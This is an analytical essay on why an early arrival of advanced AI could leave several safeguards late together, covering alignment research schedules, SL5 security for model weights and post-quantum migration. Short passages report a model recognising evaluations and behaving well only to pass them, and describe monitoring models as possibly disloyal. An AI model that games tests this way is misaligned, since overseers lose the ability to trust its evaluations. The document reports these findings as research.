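*Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding to it, and being resilient enough to survive it. Extinction is most likely when all three are weak, so a cause that weakens them together is especially dangerous. The paper uses the term "risk factor" for an event or condition that weakens the layers without itself threatening immediate extinction. The early arrival of advanced AI could have that effect.

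Plan A is closer to a plan that needs all five of its safeguards. Its agreement achieves little without verification, and its pause achieves little without alignment research to fill it. Treating the safeguards as independent underestimates such a plan's chance of success, but one late safeguard may still be enough to ruin it. If that happens, whether the other four are also late mainly affects how much protection is left.

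### Safeguards that wait for one another

Some safeguards cannot start until others have made progress. An international agreement probably needs public concern first, because politicians rarely work on problems that voters ignore. Political will comes next, then negotiation, and finally verification that each side is keeping its promises.

When steps run one after another, their delays add up. If each of the four steps takes 18 months and the first begins at the start of 2026, verification is working by the start of 2032. If each step overruns by six months, it is working by the start of 2034. If the four steps ran side by side, the same overruns would delay the finish by six months instead of two years. Hurrying verification, the last step, cannot make up the two years, because it is only planned to take 18 months. A late start may also leave the people responsible for it with no time at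 all.

The steps can partly overlap. Engineers can develop monitoring equipment before diplomats agree where to put it, and officials can draft a treaty before their leaders want one. These preparations shorten the critical path, but somebody has to pay for them before there is much political support.

The formula includes only one connection between the safeguards, the shared date. If some safeguards can't be ready until others are, joint failure is more likely than the formula suggests. Suppose that in the five-safeguard example the laws and the agreement both need public support to be ready first. Then all five are late whenever alignment research, security and public support are late, so the chance that all five are late is about 26% instead of 16%.

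The agreement can also change when AI arrives. In the version of the example where no safeguard has to wait for another, an agreement finished by 2028 might delay AI until 2035. The other four safeguards would then each have a 90% chance of being ready, and the chance of having all five would rise from 30% to 36%. The chance that all five are late would stay at 16.4%, because in those cases there is no agreement to delay AI. An agreement can give the other safeguards more time only if it is finished early, and it requires one of the longest sequences of steps.

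### Graceful failure and joint failure

A plan fails gracefully if its protection declines roughly in line with the time lost, and jointly if one shift in the arrival date of advanced AI leaves several safeguards giving almost no protection.

Much depends on whether a safeguard is useful before it is complete. Training alignment researchers gradually becomes more valuable, since each one can start work without waiting for the rest. A two-country agreement that only one country has signed is worth far less than half as much as one that both have signed. Security can be either kind, depending on the attacker. Each weakness that engineers fix may keep out some criminals, but a leading state's spies can look for any that remain, so against them an almost secure building may be little better than an insecure one.

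Suppose five teams start work at the beginning of 2026 on safeguards that take three, four, six, eight and nine years. If work proceeds at a steady pace, an earlier arrival has the following effect:

| AI arrives at the start of | Safeguards finished | Average share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5 | 100% |
| 2033 | 3 | 93% |
| 2031 | 2 | 80% |
| 2029 | 1 | 59% |
| 2028 | 0 | 39% |

If each safeguard's value rises in proportion to the work done, about two-fifths of the planned protection would still be in place when advanced AI arrives in 2028. If each safeguard works only when complete, there would be none. Real safeguards are probably between these extremes, and the premise about half-built safeguards implies that they are closer to the second.

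Even safeguards that work only when complete do not have to fail together. In the table, the plan loses two safeguards when the arrival date moves from 2035 to 2033, and one more when it moves to 2031. A plan can therefore lose its protection gradually, either because its safeguards are useful while unfinished or because they finish at different times. The safeguards all fail together only if the arrival date moves by a large amount compared with the spread of their finishing dates.

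The speed of the change also matters. If the forecast moves earlier by one year at a time, planners can abandon the nine-year safeguard early and move its staff to one they can still finish. If it moves from 2035 to 2028 in a single revision, five teams may find out at once that their safeguards will all be late.

### Staggered dates and partial substitutes

One objection is that no sensible planner would build five identical safeguards for one date. Real plans mix quick measures with slow ones, and some safeguards can partly substitute for others.

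In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that a community this uncertain should spread its work across early and late dates. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI arrives before then, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

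Ord's calculation is sound for a single project, but if a plan consists of several five-year projects, all of them would come too late in the same one-in-five cases. The plan needs some projects that would be finished in time even in those cases.

Adding one quick safeguard helps some plans a lot and others hardly at all. Suppose one of the five in the original example has a 90% chance of being ready on either date. The chance that all five are late falls from 16.4% to 2%, but the chance that all five are ready stays at about 30%, because it still depends mainly on the four slow safeguards. Staggering the dates therefore largely answers the objection that everything might be late at once, but does little for a plan that needs every safeguard to be ready.

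Substituting one safeguard for another has similar limits. Strong security can partly replace an international agreement, because a company protected from theft can slow down with less risk that a rival will copy its work and overtake it. But security does not improve a model's goals, and even a perfectly aligned model does not stop another country from building a dangerous one.

Where safeguards can substitute for one another, how much their readiness depends on the date can matter more than their average reliability. Suppose a plan needs only one of its five safeguards to work and has room for a sixth. Another slow one, ready 55% of the time on average, would reduce the chance that all of them are late from 16.4% to 13.1%. One with only a 25% chance of being ready, but the same chance on either date, would reduce it to 12.3%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that alignment researchers should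 often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

A reserve helps only if people can use it quickly. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* proposes doing the slow part of the work in advance. Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, is meant to withstand operations by the most capable states. The task force thinks that, on the default path, AI companies will probably not reach this level before AI automates AI research. It wants to prepare the designs and standards so that a company could activate this level of security within three to six months of deciding to. If that works, the company could decide much later, although the preparation would still have to start early.

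The ideal substitute would be more likely to be ready if AI came early than if it came late. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes the equivalent for computer programs. If the teams have to use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for another, and the programs can then fail together even less often than independent ones would. Popov and Littlewood consider this possible but unlikely in practice. Public support might follow this pattern in some circumstances. Forethought warns that if many years pass without dramatic effects, people who raised the alarm about AI may lose influence, so public support could be weaker in 2035 than in 2028.

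## Alignment research that needs more years than remain

Alignment research is hard to schedule because nobody knows how many years it requires. In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the central problems. That autumn, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, typically expected AGI in about nine years. MIRI still thought the field was very unlikely to finish in time. How much alignment research suffers if AGI arrives earlier depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence and how useful unfinished research is.

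### Research in sequence and research in parallel

Some research is easy to divide. If a company wants to test a model for 100 kinds of dangerous behaviour, 100 people can take one each. Other research has to be done in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Hiring 100 more mathematicians wouldn't let them prove a theorem about an AI's goals before somebody has found a workable definition of a goal.

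Suppose a research agenda contains a chain of steps that takes S years however many people work on it, plus W person-years of other work that n people can share. If both go on side by side:

years to finish = the larger of S and W ÷ n

Suppose a research agenda has steps that must be done in order and take eight years in total, plus 400 person-years of other work that can be divided among people. Forty people would need ten years to finish it and 50 would need eight, but even 400 people would need eight because the sequential steps take that long. If advanced AI arrives in five years, no amount of hiring will finish the agenda in time.

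Better tools can sometimes speed up research that has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory, who have to find, build and test changes over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run many of the tests at once. People building more capable AI also have to do some of their work in sequence, so this constraint may delay advanced AI as well as the alignment research needed to make it safe.

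More people also help when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each approach to a theoretical problem takes at least 5 years, after which it has a constant chance of success per unit of time and takes another 25 years on average. A single approach takes 30 years on average. With 20 independent approaches, the first success comes after 5 + 25/20, or 6¼, years on average. Adding more approaches brings the average closer to 5 years but never below it.

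Alignment theory probably has few independent approaches. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader found this hopeful, because Einstein's and Darwin's work suggested that conceptual progress can come suddenly once somebody drops a wrong assumption. But Einstein and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their cases are weak evidence of how long a typical attempt takes.

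The main alignment agendas differ in how much of their work people can share:

| Agenda | What must happen in sequence | What people can share |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency, which studies what goals and decisions are in any intelligent system | Most of it, since each concept builds on earlier ones | Rival attempts at the basic concepts |
| Mechanistic interpretability, which works out how a model computes its answers | Inventing methods, each of which fixes a failure of the last | Applying a method to millions of parts of a model |
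| Evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Little, though some tests must wait for models that show the behaviour | Writing and running the tests |
| Training methods for current models | Little, though each new generation of models needs fresh checks | Trying and comparing variants |

The history of interpretability shows both kinds of work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Researchers first found single neurons in image models that represented things such as cars. In language models, most neurons mixed many unrelated concepts, which blocked progress until researchers found they could separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic then identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model and used an AI to label them. The labelling was easy to divide, but nobody could have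 started it before the autoencoder worked.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he chose the deadline because he wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and results that would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly.

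The plan's steps had to happen in order, with no spare time between them. By mid-2025, the team wanted to know which techniques could make an AI alignment researcher trustworthy. By mid-2026, it wanted to have mostly finished building that researcher, leaving a year to use it to work on aligning superintelligence. Leike pointed out that if AI progress slowed, the project could take longer without harm because the problem would be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive within four years, the team would have to adapt the plan, though he didn't say how.

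OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, more than a year before the mid-2025 milestone. The reasons people gave had little to do with timelines. Leike resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). About six people familiar with the team said that it never got close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team had also lost its most influential advocate when Sutskever stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that relied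 more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones.

So a safeguard's schedule can lose its spare time even if forecasts don't change. A team that restarted the same four-year plan in May 2024 would finish in May 2028. All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher before then.

### MIRI's turn to policy

Timelines were part of the reason MIRI moved its main effort in 2023 from technical research to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI needed few further advances in algorithms. The public and politicians had also been more receptive to warnings about extinction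 than MIRI expected, so an agreement looked less hopeless.

MIRI had other reasons to doubt its research. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, it wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years and their mean was 14.6. OpenAI planned to solve alignment in less than half of those nine years. The two organisations therefore seem to have disagreed much more about how long alignment takes than about when AI would arrive. If MIRI was right about the difficulty, bringing the date forward from 2032 to 2028 would make little difference to alignment research, which would be late either way. Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, even thought people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence.

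Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with its new priorities. She argued that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the medium to long term, and she wanted it to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards.

MIRI hasn't given up on alignment research, but it wants governments to provide the time for it. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for an agreement that would hold AI back long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. This strategy takes a long time because governments must reach an agreement before the research can be finished. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, although it knew of no better plan.

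### The race to understand AI models

Amodei was more hopeful about the research but worried that it would come too late. He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would give developers an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the scan.

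He proposed to close the gap with more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would not cover even the smallest gap his dates allow. But Anthropic's target was more modest than the full scan. It wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

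Amodei writes as if no one could control how fast AI advances, though his company helps set the pace. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it harder for interpretability research to mature in time, unless AI speeds up that research by as much.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. It now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI and measures progress on practical test tasks. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

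Disappointing results were a major reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that detectors built with them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders' description of a model also contained significant errors that showed no sign of going away. The team had learned that complete understanding would take longer than it had hoped, which reduces slack even if the arrival date stays the same.

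The team adopted the new approach partly because it thought AGI was likely enough within two to five years to favour research that would pay off by then. But it also argued that research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away, and that either argument alone would justify much of the change.

The team was also responding to new opportunities. For example, recent models sometimes recognise when somebody is testing them, and researchers could not study this properly until models did it. When research depends on more capable models, faster AI progress brings forward both its start and its deadline. Researchers lose time for this work mainly if the takeoff is faster too.

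Some researchers think the retreat went too far. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the search for complete understanding is making plenty of progress and finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how models compute. Full understanding would help most where several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic objected to choosing research by whether it will pay off within ten years, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can make AI much safer should generally prefer them.

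### The "anytime" approach and what it leaves out

Google DeepMind's wider safety strategy of April 2025, the "anytime" approach of Shah and colleagues, has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model well, using AI to help people judge work they could not easily check alone. In case this fails, they also monitor what the model does and restrict what it can reach, as they would with an employee who may be disloyal.

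Developers could adopt these measures quickly, but the approach covers only some of the dangers. It deals with AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a model's goals will drift for future work. Shah and colleagues plan for the capabilities that could plausibly appear in the next several steps of scaling, and postpone planning for anything more powerful.

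OpenAI had made the opposite choice in 2023, given the same uncertainty about how fast AI would develop. It chose the harder target of aligning superintelligence so that its solution would not be too weak. Google DeepMind's choice is better if human-level AI comes early and researchers then have years to work on what comes next. If a fast takeoff instead brings superintelligence within a few months, they will have only those months for all the work Google DeepMind's approach postponed.

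### Should timelines change research priorities?

The best-known argument against alignment researchers paying attention to timelines is johnswentworth's *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He estimated that it would take about 18 months for developers to implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea. He argued that unless takeoff might plausibly begin within roughly that time, researchers should look for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether they have 10 years or 100.

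An objector replied that this treats all ideas alike. Many ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them, so someone with ten years should work on different ideas from someone with 100. It might also be worth paying engineers to shorten the 18 months. The author agreed that he would care somewhat more about timelines if deployment took five years.

Even if his argument was right in 2022, it now supports the other side for anyone who gives much weight to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, so by his own rule they should already be putting the best available ideas into practice. People who accept the expert panel's later dates can still follow his original advice.

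How much priorities should change depends on the forecast. Suppose a project is useful only if researchers finish it before the Automated Coder arrives. On Halstead's August figures, a project due in January 2035 is half as likely to be in time as one due in January 2030, so it has to be twice as valuable to be an equally good bet. That factor of two matters when projects are similar, but a tenfold difference in the quality of the ideas easily outweighs it. This is probably the best reason to keep some slow research going, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas are ten times better, whereas researchers can at least estimate which projects will take ten years.

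A reply to Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives further reasons to focus on the early arrival of advanced AI: fewer people are preparing for it, it is probably more dangerous, and researchers can aim their work more accurately at a world that has changed less. It also puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within five years at 50%.

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) defends slow research on different grounds in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argues that people can use even a hopelessly incomplete theory to guide what future AI researchers work on, and that without it they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. On this view, the theory can be unfinished when AI arrives, as long as it is clear enough for an AI to continue.

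Readers disagreed about how much this saves. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to spend computing power on the theory, so researchers would first have to persuade the AI companies that it was worth pursuing. The 2022 argument's author replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models, which at the time were not far behind the best. That reply is weaker now that the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. It takes time away from work on current systems or policy, and if the theory is wrong, it could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction.

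### What unfinished research is worth

Half-built safeguards can still be useful, and alignment research is one of the better examples. Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing. In an Anthropic experiment, one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools that were far from complete.

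Google DeepMind describes a more practical example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, and their best tool came from comparing a single pair of prompts. It worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

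Research also remains useful after the organisation that produced it is gone, whereas a half-finished secure building is of little use to a company in another city. The Superalignment team lasted less than a year, but anyone can build on the experiments it published on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

The same Sonnet 4.5 tests show how unfinished research can do harm. If nobody had investigated the zero, the company might have released the model with too much confidence in it. In his interview with Filan, Leike worried most about the case where a model is probably aligned, but some experts still have doubts and each week of delay is very expensive. An unreliable test could then decide the matter in favour of release. A partial result is therefore most useful when its users know what it misses.

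The usefulness of unfinished alignment research also depends on how capable the AI is. For systems around human level, each better test or monitor probably removes some of the risk, so losing half the time might reduce the benefit by roughly half, or less if researchers do the most useful work first. Superintelligence is different because current methods rely on people being able to judge what a model does. OpenAI said in 2023 that these methods would not scale to superintelligence. If aligning superintelligence requires a theory that takes 15 years to develop, ten years of work may produce concepts that others can build on, but no method that a developer could safely rely on.

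## Securing AI systems against theft when construction takes years

Security work, unlike published research, mostly goes into particular buildings, chips and staff. Much of it protects nothing until a company moves its models to those facilities.

The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The theft is also permanent, because the owner can't recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

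### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, and estimated how well each group could use each one. It also described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each group.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should keep out |
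|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies on routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states' agencies on top-priority operations |

The last group is far stronger than the attackers most companies prepare for. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. Such attackers can bypass a company's software defenses by recruiting an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery or getting into the building. SL5 therefore requires secure facilities, hardware, staff and suppliers, which a software update can't provide.

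### What the SL5 standard puts first

The SL5 Task Force published this standard as a preliminary draft in March 2026, a year after its founding. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version covers only measures with long lead times, because companies have to start on those now to meet that date. Many ordinary security controls are also necessary, but the task force left them for later versions.

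Buildings are the clearest example of security features a company can't easily add later. The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, and all its equipment sits in rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Builders have to include shielding against escaping radio signals in the original construction as far as they can, and the choice of site affects how many layers of protection fit around the rooms. The owner of an ordinary data centre would probably have to rebuild much of it to meet these requirements.

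Chips take years because their makers need that long to develop the security features SL5 requires. At SL5, an AI chip has to protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around it or has the chip in hand. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. AI companies therefore have to ask for these features while makers are still working out a chip's basic design. A company that waits until it needs SL5 may find that nobody sells a suitable chip. It might manage with existing chips by running only a small set of carefully checked programs on them, but that would complicate its own engineering.

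Vetting staff also takes time. Only people with the highest of five clearances could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. To grant those clearances, a company needs investigators to interview employees and their references, a monitoring programme, and legal advice for each country where it operates. If private vetting still isn't good enough, the company may need a classified government contract or a new law, and this part of security would then have to wait for officials or legislators.

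Some of the requirements have no known lead time. Companies have to inspect the components they buy and screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. Nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker. The standard calls for isolating new data and investing in detection research, but a company could finish its buildings on time and still lack a working detector.

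It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres from the most capable states. If not, companies would have to physically move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A company planning to train this way needs the answer before it chooses where to build.

### Paying early for the choice of SL5

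The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months, which would spare them from working under SL5 conditions right away. Switching too early would make staff wait for permission to run experiments and let fewer of them use the newest models. Safety researchers might suffer most, because much of their work is testing those models. Preparing early has option value, because a company that does part of the work now can still choose SL5 later.

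Suppose preparing for SL5 takes three years and switching it on takes another six months. One company starts preparing at the beginning of 2026, while another waits until it decides it needs SL5.

| Company decides at the start of | SL5 works, if preparation began in 2026 | SL5 works, if preparation begins with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 2029 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
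| 2030 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

Early preparation saves two or three years. But a company reaches SL5 within six months of its decision only if the preparation is already complete. A company that decides in 2028, before the preparation is complete, still waits a year and a half.

The option also requires a company to pay most of the construction costs up front. The task force can write designs and standards so that each company doesn't have to work them out alone, but a company can switch on SL5 within six months only if it already has a suitable building, suitable chips and vetted staff. It can still postpone the daily inconvenience of working under SL5.

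The task force expects that, on the default path, SL5 will come only after AI research is automated. That would be too late for its main purpose, which is to protect a company approaching full automation of its research. At that stage, a stolen model could help a rival state build better ones.

Even the task force's own target may be too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in November. If companies finished preparing at the start of 2028 and needed only three months to switch SL5 on, it would be working in April 2028. If they finished at the end of 2029 and needed six months, it would be working in mid-2030. The expert panel's median of 2050 would leave about two decades to spare. A company that takes the earlier forecasts seriously could also hold back its most advanced research until its security was ready.

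### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, doubts that companies will pay for this on their own. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals or tampers with its model, and that it falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. Nevo therefore proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, led by the White House's National Security Council and science office.

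The aim is again to make SL5 available without requiring everyone to use it at once, but the government can provide things that companies can't. It could release protective hardware technology that it has kept to itself, share classified warnings about spies, and have its own hackers test AI companies' security every quarter. It could also change employment law to allow more thorough vetting, as it already has for nuclear plants.

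The buildings are the hardest part to fit into the schedule. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites, and then build full-scale ones, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A sprint that began in January 2027 would end between the start of 2029 and the start of 2030, no earlier than the task force's target. Full-scale construction would start only after a successful pilot, so a delay in either of the first two steps would push it back.

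But the pilots would be useful before the rest was finished. They could run trained models, though not train large new ones, and could house a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous only after training. Nevo also thinks each of the proposed measures is worth taking by itself, so even an interrupted sprint would provide some protection.

### How far companies and governments have got

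AI companies do not publish their security levels. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, estimated in her talk *Security* that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4. If that is still roughly right, most are at least two levels short of SL5.

Companies also have little official guidance. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and concluded that the standards were not designed for such sites. For example, they do not treat a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, as a target for spies. Companies therefore either treat the sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own rules.

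NIST has begun to fill the gap with a draft, SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the guidance is voluntary for private companies, although NIST's security guidance often ends up in government contracts. The draft covers the computing environment. NIST left the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. The SL5 Task Force began with several of these because they take longest, which is nearly the reverse of NIST's order. NIST's order is reasonable if the aim is to improve existing data centres quickly, but it gives little help to a company designing a new one now.

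The most encouraging development is a design for SL5 data centres that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could build them today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most important components work as intended.

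These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government that wants to use a trained model safely, but not a company whose researchers change their software every day. The SL5 standard is mainly for companies approaching automated research, and they would still need a secure place to do it. Even the simpler sites, which rely on proven technology, still need detailed design and prototypes before they can protect a model.

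### What partial security is worth

If a company can't reach SL5 in time, it may still gain a lot from SL3 or SL4. Each improvement reduces the number of groups that could steal its models. A state that stole one would probably try to keep it from criminals and terrorists, so theft by a state might be less dangerous than theft by a gang that sold copies.

Partial security helps more against weak attackers than strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has ten weaknesses, and each gives a state's spies a 20% chance of stealing the model in a given year. If they try all ten, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, their chance of success is 89%. Fixing five weaknesses lowers it to 67%, removing only about a quarter of the risk. For a criminal gang with a 2% chance at each weakness, the same repairs lower the total from 18% to 10%, removing nearly half. Fixing the worst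 weaknesses first would improve the result in both cases.

Delaying a theft also helps, especially when AI is advancing quickly. If better security makes spies take an extra year to steal a model, the model will be a year older when they get it. At the pace METR has measured for recent models, the newest model could by then complete tasks about ten times as long as the stolen one can. Delay helps less once models can automate AI research, because a rival could use even a slightly old model to catch up.

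Experts disagree about how much security is enough. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Either view would weaken the case for starting SL5 construction years ahead, since on the first view SL3 would be enough and quicker to reach, and on the second SL5 would fail anyway. The case is strongest if SL5 would work and lower levels would not, which is plausible but hard to test in public.

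Protecting a model's weights also doesn't protect the ideas used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a discovery about how to train better models may be spread across source code, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. A rival with enough chips could then use the discovery to train its own model. So even if a company protected its weights perfectly, it could slow down only a limited amount without losing its lead.

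### The encryption deadline that moved from 2035 to 2027

The replacement of the internet's encryption shows what can happen to a long security schedule when a threat arrives early. A quantum computer could break the common forms of public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys over an open network and to sign data. NIST's replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics.

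The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) set the original US goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035, and in 2024 NIST proposed forbidding the old cryptographic methods after that year. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order from June 2026, gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace their methods for agreeing on keys and until the end of 2031 to replace their digital signature methods, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

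The order gives quantum computers as its reason. It also warns that spies may be collecting encrypted data now to read later, so for information that has to stay secret for years the real deadline is earlier:

date of need = date when attackers can read the data − years it must stay secret

If attackers become able to decrypt old messages in 2035, messages that must stay secret for ten years needed the new encryption by 2025, so a migration that finishes on schedule in 2035 would be ten years late for them. If attackers gain that ability in 2030, those messages needed the new encryption by 2020, before the standards existed.

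Governments and companies gained another reason to hurry in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies have told the US government and are withholding their methods.

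The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up their migration (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would finish their own migration by the middle of 2027, less than seven months away, instead of in several years, and would move their most critical systems sooner.

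Officials and companies did not all convey the same urgency. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised organisations to assume that anything using the two most common older methods could be at risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most users. Criminals still cannot read everyone's messages, so the 2035 plan has not failed in that sense, but two companies that know what the weaknesses are no longer think they can wait several years.

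The new target also shows that some long schedules include a lot of waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly plan to finish in months if their old schedule had been several years of unavoidable work. They can move quickly because NIST finished the first replacement standards two years before this need for them arose. If NIST had waited for proof that the old methods were weak, the companies would have had nothing to switch to. Its early work gave them the kind of option that the SL5 Task Force wants to create for AI data centres.

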